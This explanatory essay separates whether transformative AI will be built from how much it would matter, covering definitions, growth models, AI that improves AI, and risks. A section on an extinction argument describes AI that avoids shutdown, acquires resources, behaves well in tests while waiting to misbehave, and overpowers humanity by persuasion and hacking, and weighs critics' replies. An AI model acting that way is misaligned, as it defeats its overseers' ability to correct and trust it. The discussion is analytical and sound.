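# Transformative AI: whether it will be built, and how much it would matter if it were

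## What are the two questions, and how do they combine?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters, economists and people who work on AI policy disagree about two questions: whether and when anyone will build such AI, and how much would change if someone did. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, though in everyday conversation people tend to combine them into general enthusiasm or doubt.

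Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, both say that AI is overhyped. Anna thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people can, is probably a lifetime away, but she would expect it to transform the world economy if it came. Ben thinks AGI will be here in a few years, and that companies will buy it and carry on much as before. They disagree about both how soon AGI will come and how much it would change.

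Both have real counterparts. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, an essay on why people talk past each other about AI policy, cites the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect progress toward AGI to take decades. It also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who guessed in 2023 that advanced AI would add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual US growth. Cowen's guess is only loosely about effects, because "advanced" could mean almost any level of ability.

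The arrival question is whether AI of a stated capability will exist, and by when. The impact question is how large its effects would be if it did exist. People who answer "very large" to the impact question hold the conditional claim, or "if we build it, it will matter" for short. This claim includes no forecast of arrival, so someone can hold it while giving AGI a one in twenty chance this century, just as an engineer can be sure that a burst dam would flood the valley and still think the dam is sound.

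Some economists have organised research around this separation. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe asking contributors to a 2025 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, to assume that the technology exists and work out what it means for their own fields. Brynjolfsson told the participants that if the technologists get anywhere close to their aims, "there's no way the economy is going to be the same." The three editors commit only to a probability above zero that the technology will arrive, although they sound much more excited in their opening pages. Korinek makes the same separation in his own overview, NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He grants that the dates are profoundly uncertain but argues that the possible consequences are big enough for economists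 to study anyway.

Sorting people by their attitude to AI hides the difference between the two questions. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI development could soon reach AGI and thereby alter society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. The first definition combines a claim about arrival with a claim about impact, so people who doubt either one are grouped together as skeptics. They include the philosopher John Searle, whom Fisher and Severini read as holding that intelligence may be inherently biological, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI's economic effects over the next ten years would be modest. Searle's argument, if it works, is about what anyone can build, not about what a successful machine would do to wages. Acemoglu's estimate depends on both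 how good AI gets within ten years and what AI of that quality does, so a low figure could reflect either.

### Definitions by ability and definitions by effect

The term "transformative AI" became common largely through Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay explaining the priorities of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined it roughly as AI that sets off a change at least as big as the one that farming or industrialisation brought. Open Philanthropy later published a clarification because readers kept associating the term with the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences and picturing something much smaller. The clarification included a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which shows that the change following the industrial revolution was far larger than those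 around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

AGI is defined by what a system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Many expert surveys use a related term, high-level machine intelligence, but they define it differently. In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it means AI that equals or beats a typical person in most professions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues, sets a far higher bar. It requires that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, though respondents could ignore tasks where being human is itself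 the point, such as sitting on a jury. A machine as good as the average accountant, translator and radiologist might meet the older definition but fall short of the newer one for decades. Even specialists mix the two up, as Sarma and colleagues do when they quote the older definition beside a result from Grace's survey.

Grace and her colleagues also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." This keeps the question about arrival, because a respondent who expects hospitals to resist machine doctors for thirty years is supposed to leave that resistance out of the answer.

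Definitions by effect also differ in how large an effect they require. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) complained that writers used "transformative" for anything from a new banking product to the end of human labour, and proposed three grades. All three involve practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The grades differ in how many parts of life the change reaches and how extreme it is.

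| Grade | The change it could bring | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly within one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to reach most important aspects of life; a pervasive rise in productivity is one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
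| Radically transformative AI | Broad, and also extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Their labels conflict with Karnofsky's. His "transformative AI" is their "radically transformative AI", and their "transformative" level is comparable to electricity, well below his threshold. Forecasts from Open Philanthropy and the research group Epoch use his scale, which is the usual one in work on timelines.

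### When the claim is true by definition

Under Karnofsky's rough definition, the conditional claim is that if someone builds AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, society will change that much. This is true by definition, so it is useless as a prediction. A sceptic about impact can't state their view in these terms, because AI with modest effects doesn't count as transformative.

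Defining transformative AI by its effects also makes forecasts of its arrival harder to interpret. Suppose a pollster uses this definition and asks Anna and Ben for the chance of transformative AI by 2040. Anna says 5 per cent because she doubts that AGI will exist by then. Ben expects AGI before the end of the decade, but he also says 5 per cent because he doubts that it will do very much. The pollster records two identical answers and can't tell from them that Anna and Ben disagree about when AGI will arrive.

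Some definitions reduce the problem without removing it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that surveyed uses of the term, cites Epoch's definition of transformative AI as AI that would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". Under this definition, AI can count as transformative even if adoption is slow. But the definition still includes the size of the effect, so no evidence could count against the conditional claim.

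To have a real dispute about how much an AI would matter, people need to define it by its abilities and then ask what effects those abilities would have. Karnofsky's more detailed 2016 definition does this only in part. It lets AI qualify in any of three ways, two of which require a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. In the first, AI can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition. In the second, AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition itself. The third requires only that AI can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. An observer could check this against job descriptions and prices without waiting to see how society changed.

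Karnofsky then says that neither definition strictly implies the other, but that anything meeting the detailed one would "quite likely" meet the rough one. Applied to the jobs route, this is the conditional claim, stated so that it could turn out false. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* makes a stronger claim, that human-level AI would "certainly" have a transformative impact, because millions of lives would change if AI could do the work of most humans. That argument moves rather quickly from AI that could do the work to AI that does it. Ben would question that step, and he would be entitled to ask for reasons.

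*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, handles the step more carefully, although it calls machines "transformative" for being able to outdo people at every task with economic value and so, "if implemented", to take over all human work. It also mentions that a few prominent people already consider AGI to be here, while its transformative economic impacts have yet to come. Someone can coherently believe both if the definition is by ability, but not if it is by effect.

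### From a working system to a changed society

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages in the move from "can" to "does". A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when people build that capability into widely used products or workflows. Society changes when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale. The arrival question is about the first stage. The impact question is about the other two, which cover how widely and quickly people use the system and what effects that use has.

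Computer scientists mostly forecast capabilities and economists mostly forecast economic change, so their forecasts can appear to contradict each other when they don't. The RAND paper gives the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both predictions could be correct. Suppose a laboratory has AGI running in 2030 but, for legal and security reasons, lets only its own staff use it. It goes on sale a few years later. Firms spend the rest of the 2030s working out which jobs to reorganize around it, and regulated industries take longer. A major effect then appears in the employment statistics in 2045.

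A fifteen-year delay would be shorter than the one that followed electrification in American manufacturing, where productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. Software spreads faster than electric motors, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and a capable enough AI might help with its own rollout, so the electrification lag is a poor guide to how long AI's would be. But it does show that a lag of this length is ordinary for a technology.

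Effects can also become unavoidable before anyone sees them. Open Philanthropy suggests that the impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, before most of it had happened. A forecaster who says "transformative AI by 2036" might therefore be predicting when a system will exist, when its consequences will become hard to stop, or when they will show up in statistics, and these dates could be decades apart.

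Some disagreements have causes other than mismatched definitions. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Asking the researcher and the economist each other's questions would show whether they really disagree. They do if the economist says that employment would barely change by 2045 even with AGI on sale in 2032, and the researcher says that employment would collapse.

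### Putting the answers together

Most decisions need a single overall expectation, and arrival and impact both feed into it:

Expected effect = the sum, over all scenarios, of P(scenario) × (effect given that scenario)

P stands for probability. The scenarios must not overlap and must together cover everything that could happen, so that their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Each effect is a conditional forecast, which assumes that its scenario occurs. Multiplying each effect by its scenario's probability and adding the results gives an unconditional forecast.

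Suppose Anna and Ben measure AI's effect in extra percentage points of annual economic growth over some fixed period. Ben puts the chance of AGI at 80 per cent and expects it to add 1 point. Anna puts the chance at 10 per cent and expects 8 points. For simplicity, both expect no extra growth from AI if AGI isn't built. Ben's expected effect is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points, and Anna's is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points. A government that asked them only for a best estimate of AI's contribution to growth would conclude that they agreed, even though they disagree about both the chance of AGI and the size of its effect.

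They differ by a factor of eight on both questions, and the same news ought to move them by very different amounts.

| | Ben's expected extra growth | Anna's expected extra growth |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Each raises the chance of AGI by 10 percentage points | 0.9 points | 1.6 points |
| A laboratory demonstrates AGI beyond doubt | 1 point | 8 points |
| Strong evidence shows that AGI could add at most 1 point | 0.8 points | 0.1 points |

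Ben can mostly ignore the laboratories, because he already expects them to succeed and thinks their success would matter little. He would change his mind if he saw a factory or a law firm where AI had doubled output. Anna should watch the laboratories closely, because a modest rise in her estimate of their chances doubles her forecast. Her forecast would fall almost to zero if an economic argument convinced her that the effects would be small.

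The two advisers also agree only if the government asks about the economy's growth rate, not its size. Growth compounds, so equal average growth rates don't produce equal average outcomes. Suppose the economy would grow at 2 per cent a year without AGI. After twenty years it would be about 1.5 times its starting size. With AGI it would be 1.8 times as large on Ben's view and 6.7 times as large on Anna's. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities, Ben expects an economy about 1.7 times its present size, and Anna expects one about 2.0 times.

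A serious forecast should also count the effects AI could have without AGI. The belief that AGI is far off is therefore a weaker reason to expect little from AI than it sounds. Karnofsky deliberately left room for AI that transforms the world through a few domains while lacking many human abilities, for instance by generating hypotheses and designing experiments well enough to speed up science. Narayanan and Kapoor have doubts about AGI but allow that a collection of specialised systems might have transformative effects. If Anna thinks such a scenario has a 20 per cent chance and would add 2 points of growth, her total rises from 0.8 to 1.2 points without any change in her view of AGI.

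Scenarios can be split further by stage. Ben's 1 point of growth might be an average of two equally likely outcomes, 2 points if firms adopt AGI within the period and none if they don't. In that case he should care a great deal about adoption figures, which he couldn't tell from the 1-point estimate alone.

### How much is "matter"?

The conditional claim has weak, middle and strong forms, and people often attack one and believe they have refuted another.

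The weak form of the claim is that AGI would have large economic effects, comparable to those of electricity. Modest extra growth would be enough for this. Half a percentage point of extra annual growth, the top of Cowen's range, would leave an economy about 10 per cent larger after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. A person could accept Cowen's figure, agree that AI will matter in this sense, and still find talk of a new industrial revolution absurd.

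The middle form takes that talk literally. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, groups AI that can match or exceed human abilities with the plough and the steam engine. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines whom Our World in Data cites, quantified the idea as software that brings growth in gross world product to 20 or 30 per cent a year. The historical parallel is weaker than it looks. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused change on this scale alone, since clusters of technologies seem to have done it together with other social factors. They add that AI may be less a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them.

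In the strong form, AI would cause human extinction, or might well do so. The Center for AI Safety's public statement of May 2023, which Geoffrey Hinton and many other researchers signed, made this risk famous. The strong form needs a premise that the middle form does not, such as people losing control of the systems they build. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee distinguished the two, saying that he was worried about loss of control but that, even setting that aside, the technology AI companies describe would make all cognitive labour economically redundant. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* likewise calls full AGI a fundamental shift in the nature of the world, but says the outcome depends on the technology, its developers' choices and the state of the world around them.

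The middle form is also neutral between good and bad. Fisher and Severini argue that whether AGI would transform society comes logically before whether the transformation would help or harm, and that people often overlook the first question because extinction makes better headlines. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked about the outcome in a way that didn't depend on when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive. They had to assume that it will exist at some point, then divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, ranging from extremely good, through more or less neutral, to extremely bad, such as human extinction.

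The three forms are not quite successive steps, because AI could cause extinction without first producing economic growth. In one scenario from Convergence Analysis's survey, a malicious actor uses advanced AI, which need not be generally intelligent, to develop and spread a virus that kills nearly everyone. Someone could expect AI to do very little for productivity and still take that risk seriously, and disappointing growth figures would not be evidence against it.

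## Why would transformative AI matter if it were built?

Ben expects AGI within a few years and little change afterwards. People who think he is wrong have several separate arguments. Some of them are thinking of AI that can do every job, and others of AI that is good at research or at designing weapons. The most detailed arguments are the ones economists have made about growth.

### Machines that can do the work

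Economists usually describe an economy's output as a function of technology, capital and labour. Capital means machines, buildings and computers. Technology covers all the know-how that lets the same machines and workers produce more. A common version of the function is:

Output = technology × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7

The exponents add up to 1, so an economy with twice the machines and twice the workers produces twice as much. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 23 per cent, because the same workers have to run them all. Wear and tear doubles along with the machines, so eventually all of a country's saving goes into replacing old equipment, and growth from investment stops. Since saving can add machines but not workers, income per person rises in the long run only as fast as technology improves. In the most advanced economies it has risen by about 2 per cent a year since 1900,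 according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy.

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, reserve the term "transformative AI" for this case, in which capital replaces labour well enough to drive growth on its own. (Their definition is narrower than Karnofsky's.) In the simplest model, what machines produce and what people produce just add together, and extra machines never run short of people to operate them. Once machines produce nearly everything, the stock of capital grows at this rate:

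Growth rate = saving rate × output-to-capital ratio − depreciation rate

Suppose that people save 25 per cent of output and that 5 per cent of the capital stock wears out each year. If $100 of capital produces $40 of goods a year, roughly as in a rich country today, people invest $10 and $5 of capital wears out. The economy grows by 5 per cent a year and doubles in about fourteen years, without new workers or ideas. That is fast, but hardly a new industrial revolution. If $100 of capital produces $140 of goods a year, people invest $35, and the economy grows by 30 per cent a year and doubles in less than three years. Davidson calls growth in gross world product (GWP), the combined output of all countries, "explosive" when it exceeds 30 per cent a year.

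So a great deal depends on how cheaply a machine can do a worker's job. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate the cost from the computing power of the human brain and the price of AI chips, and arrive at about $15,000 for an AI system that does one worker's job. In their model, growth passes 30 per cent if:

Cost per AI worker ≤ (saving rate)^(10/7) × $150,000

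If an AI worker costs $15,000, a saving rate of about 20 per cent is enough for 30 per cent growth, and Western countries have historically saved about that much. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu's high estimate is ten times their central one, which would raise the cost of an AI worker to $150,000. People would then have to save everything they earned to reach 30 per cent growth. At a saving rate of 20 per cent, the same equations give growth of about 6 per cent. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold gap would close in a little over eight years. However, the $15,000 excludes the cost of robot bodies for physical work.

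Automation on this scale would also change who earns income. In the simple model, if machines start out producing half of all output and their number grows by 30 per cent a year, workers' share of income falls from 50 per cent to under 7 per cent in ten years. Workers wouldn't necessarily become poorer, because they would have a small share of a much larger total. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on whether investors move capital from the equipment people work with to robots.

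### Machines that also have the ideas

Growth in gross world product took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 per cent. Davidson explains this acceleration with a loop in which new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they became richer, and growth in frontier economies has been roughly constant since about 1900. Davidson argues that AI that could do both research and ordinary work would restore the loop, because extra output could pay for more AI systems.

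Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends on how much an extra 1 per cent of investment returns. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that 1 per cent more research effort eventually improves technology by only about 0.32 per cent, because ideas get harder to find.

| | Extra output from 1% more inputs | Extra output from better technology | Total |
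|---|---|---|---|
| Investment can add only capital | 0.30% | 0.32% | 0.62% |
| Investment can add capital and AI workers | 1.00% | 0.32% | 1.32% |

Growth accelerates if the total is above 1 per cent, because each round of investment then pays for a larger one. Below 1 per cent, the rounds get smaller and growth isn't self-reinforcing. Acceleration continues as long as the direct return to extra machines and AI workers stays above 0.68 per cent, which leaves some room for error.

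Suppose that, in the earlier example, inventions raise the output-to-capital ratio by 10 per cent a year, starting from 1.4. The stock of machines then grows by 30 per cent in the first year and by 86 per cent a year ten years later. Taken literally, some models of this kind imply that output becomes infinite on a definite date, which Davidson lists among the objections to them. A more sensible reading is that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

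Limited land and minerals needn't stop an AI-driven rise in growth early. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if natural resources earn 5 per cent of income, full automation would still raise the steady growth rate more than tenfold. They are less sure that automating research alone would transform the economy, though it would speed up a transformation that automated production had already begun.

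Erdil and Besiroglu have another argument, which doesn't require full automation. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of tasks so cheaply that the supply is practically unlimited, and workers and other resources move to the remaining 10 per cent. Even on a cautious assumption about how well the economy can substitute one task for another, output rises a hundredfold. This rise happens only once, so annual growth depends on how long the transition takes. It would average 30 per cent over 17 years, or 12 per cent over 40 years. If AI instead provided only ten times today's input on every automated task, output could rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than their others.

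None of these economists treats explosive growth as certain to follow from AGI. Davidson calls it "plausible but far from certain", and Erdil and Besiroglu report that he put the chance at 30 per cent this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is about as likely as not this century, given AI that can do most or all of the economy's tasks, and consider anything below 20 per cent unreasonably low. In their introduction, they give similar odds that widespread automation will happen and explosive growth will follow, which is a more demanding claim. Someone who gives such automation a 60 per cent chance can't accept both estimates, because even odds of explosive growth after automation would make the chance of both only 30 per cent.

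Davidson also found a survey in which every economist thought it 90 per cent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 per cent a year up to 2100. But the survey didn't mention AGI, so their answers don't show whether they doubted that it would arrive or that it would raise growth much.

The agreement among so many growth models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they start by assuming that machines can take over most or all of the work people do. Trammell has become more cautious about what these models can establish. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), he writes that we can learn little from theory alone about how full automation would affect familiar economic variables.

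### AI that improves AI

AI might transform AI research before the wider economy, because research mainly needs computers and people to do the thinking, while an economy that doubles every three years also needs factories, power stations and probably robots. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

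*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year, while the amount needed to run AI of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together these trends would multiply the number of AIs doing research by 25 each year, compared with growth of about 4 per cent in human research effort. If AI's contribution matched that of all human researchers, the combined effort would be about thirteen times as large a year later.

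One forecast is that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive. The forecast assumes that current trends continue until AI matches human researchers, and that much more thinking produces much more technology.

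A further question is whether AI's own contribution to research would be enough to carry it from human level to far beyond. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They roughly estimate the threshold as a 15 per cent rise in research productivity per point. That much extra research would eventually make AI training about 15 per cent more efficient, which would raise ability by about one more point and so repeat the cycle.

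They estimate that each point has recently brought a gain of about 9 per cent. That is only a little over half of what the next point requires, so a burst of progress fades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold using a "reproduction number", much like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, improvements compound across development cycles. Progress needn't visibly accelerate when the number passes 1, and it can also be rapid while the number is still below 1.

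Small changes to the inputs can reverse the 9 per cent result. It is based on an estimate by Anthropic's engineers that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated. If the true gain was twofold, each point raised productivity by only about 4 per cent. But if the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points, each of those raised it by 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

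The threshold is also uncertain. It is based on the assumption that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, but one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is a cut to a tenth. Using that estimate in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so even 9 per cent would be enough. Research inputs may also have been growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. Two members of the team say in a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

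In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a more dramatic result because they consider what would happen after full automation. Their simple simulation automates all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and lets higher output pay for more research. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. This result is compatible with a weak feedback loop today, since AI now does only part of the research.

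Even a self-sustaining intelligence explosion in AI laboratories might leave most of the economy largely unchanged, and it need not produce 30 per cent economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI might become extraordinarily good at mathematics, coding and other work that a computer can check, but improve slowly at messier jobs. They consider this more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

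### Who controls the machines

Fast progress would magnify small leads. If two companies are six months apart and AI speeds up research tenfold, the leader would be five years ahead at today's pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power between companies or countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the extreme case, in which whoever controls superintelligence takes over, "human takeover".

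AI could also remove an old check on rulers. They have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to tax, and all of these people can refuse. A ruler with AI that obediently did these people's jobs would depend on far fewer people. This could happen without automating all labour, though a collapse in workers' share of income would weaken workers further.

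A leader in transformative AI with a large enough advantage might need only months to make its position permanent, which may be too little time for the technology to spread to others. Valuable technology does spread, but it can take decades. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up.

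Institutions would have little time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times faster, which would have given President Kennedy about twenty minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They also say AI could bring technologies such as bioweapons and drone swarms sooner. Such a weapon could do immense harm even if power remained widely spread, and AI would need only one of the relevant abilities to help someone make it.

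### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, state an extreme conditional claim in the title of their 2025 book. "It" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking, and they limit the claim to systems built with anything like present methods and understanding. They don't need to say when that will happen. Their argument has roughly six premises:

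1. Developers grow AI systems by training and don't design them piece by piece, so nobody can read off what a system is aiming at.
2. Training a system to behave well doesn't reliably give it the goals its trainers had in mind. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and they invented contraception.
3. A system good enough to finish long and difficult projects will pursue goals persistently and work around obstacles.
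4. For almost any goal, it helps to have more resources and to avoid being switched off, and few goals require keeping people alive.
5. A superintelligence that came into conflict with humanity would win.
6. People would get only one try, because they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

They conclude that extinction is the expected result, and they call for a worldwide halt. If each of the six premises had a 90 per cent chance of being true and the chances were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only 53 per cent. That figure is too low if the premises tend to be true or false together, but near-certainty about the conclusion still requires near-certainty about every premise.

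Critics can attack the comparison with evolution because evolution had no intentions and couldn't inspect its results, whereas developers choose the training examples, test the system and retrain it when they dislike what it does. Developers also may not need to get its goals exactly right, since even a slight concern for people might lead a superintelligence to spare them if doing so took few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system's goals could leave out human welfare altogether, and that a system could behave well in tests without sharing its trainers' goals. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu thought the evidence was too weak to assume that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, would behave well until it was strong enough not to. If it misbehaves early, companies have a selfish reason not to use it. Good behaviour in tests can't settle the matter, because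 a system waiting for a chance to misbehave would also behave well.

The sixth premise is more vulnerable. If AI improves gradually, developers will see many systems that are slightly too weak to take over, and can learn from their failures. They can also use trusted systems to monitor newer ones. The premise holds only if AI's abilities jump faster than people can learn, or if people can learn little about stronger systems from the failures of weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares stress the second possibility. The first depends largely on the research loop, and Cunningham and colleagues say that a sudden rise in ability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Evidence that AI was improving itself at an accelerating rate would strengthen the book's argument considerably, while steady progress would weaken it.

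Critics also question whether intelligence alone would be enough for an AI to defeat humanity. A superintelligence would still need laboratories, factories and people to do things for it, at least at first, and other AI systems might oppose it. It could probably get a lot of this through money, persuasion and hacking, so the objection gives more reason to think the outcome is uncertain than to think it is safe. Taken together, the critics' replies leave a serious risk, but not the near-certainty in the book's title. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that solving the problem of AI's goals wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, because people could still use obedient AI to seize power or make new weapons.

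### One machine or several?

The capabilities that these arguments assume are so different that a single date for "AGI" can't serve for all of them.

| Argument | What AI must be able to do | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining explosive growth | Nearly all work, physical and mental, cheaply | People keep investing in more machines |
| A one-off surge in output | Most tasks, perhaps 90 per cent | The change takes less than about two decades |
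| Runaway AI research | The research that improves AI | Each improvement pays for the next |
| Concentration of power | The work of soldiers and officials, or enough to give one group a decisive lead | That group keeps control of it |
| New weapons | One dangerous task, such as designing a virus | Somebody makes and uses the weapon |
| Extinction by superintelligence | Almost every kind of thinking, better than people | Its goals conflict with human survival, and it wins |

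Anna thinks AGI is probably a lifetime away, and if she is right, she can set aside the first and last arguments. She has much less reason to dismiss the argument about weapons, because a system that can't run a shop may still be able to design a virus. Someone who expects robots to remain clumsy and expensive for decades has good reason to doubt explosive growth, but little reason to think AI couldn't take over AI research.

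Ben's doubts about how much companies would change are an objection to the arguments about growth, but a laboratory can automate its own research without selling anything, and a government can replace its soldiers with AI before most offices have decided how to use it.

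## Why might its effects be smaller or slower than its capabilities suggest?

Someone can accept everything AI developers say about their systems and still doubt that AGI would change much. Its effects could be smaller than its abilities suggest because an AI that does nine-tenths of a job perfectly still leaves someone to do the rest. They could also be slower, because a company can own an excellent AI for years before working out how to use it. People who doubt that AGI would matter much if it were built often treat these as one problem.

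### The work that is left

Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to inspect a bridge and write a report, one hour on the bridge and nine at a desk. AI then makes the desk work instant. The engineer can now deal with ten bridges in the time that one used to take, and no further improvement in the AI will raise that to eleven. In general, if a share s of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before:

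Maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Automating half of a job makes it at most twice as fast, and automating 90 per cent makes it at most ten times as fast. These limits assume that the AI's share takes no time. If a ten-hour job includes nine hours of desk work and an AI does that part in one hour, the whole job still takes two hours, so the gain is only fivefold.

An economy has more room to adjust than one engineer, because people can buy more of whatever has become cheap. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a study of how much machines have contributed to growth, describe this room with a number, the elasticity of substitution, or σ. At zero, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like the desk work and the inspection. At 1 or above, no task is essential, and infinite productivity at a single task would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At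 that level every task is a "weak link", because a shortage of any one of them holds back everything else. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, then:

Output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the right-hand side is the same as in the engineer's formula.

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.3) | (σ = 0.5) | (σ = 0.75) |
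|---|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of the economy | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, taken as a third of the economy | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

On Jones and Tonetti's preferred assumption, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy a little under a fifth larger, as a one-time gain. One reason the gain is so small is that the calculation holds everything else fixed, so the office workers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. If moving them into the remaining work raised its output by half, the total gain would be nearly 80 per cent. Moving workers also helps explain the hundredfold rise that Erdil and Besiroglu get from automating 90 per cent of tasks. When σ is 0.5, the formula gives a tenfold rise, and moving everybody into the last tenth of the work multiplies that by another ten.

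The history of computers suggests that weak links do limit productivity. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital). On this estimate, better machines helped mostly because firms kept giving them new tasks. The estimate is shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people did falls from 3.6 percentage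 points a year to 0.1.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. But the players' wages have to rise with factory wages, or musicians would leave for better-paid work, so concerts get steadily more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As machines make other things cheap, a growing share of spending goes on whatever machines can't do, and the whole economy's growth rate falls towards that of its slowest-growing part.

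Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines never learn 5 per cent of the tasks. They suggest that people might keep some work for decades, such as sitting up with a confused dementia patient, rewiring an old building and playing professional sport. Once everything else is practically free, growth depends on how fast people get better at the remaining tasks, which they put at 0.5 per cent a year. Workers would do well, because almost all income would go to people doing those tasks, whereas in the simple model of full automation workers' share of income collapses.

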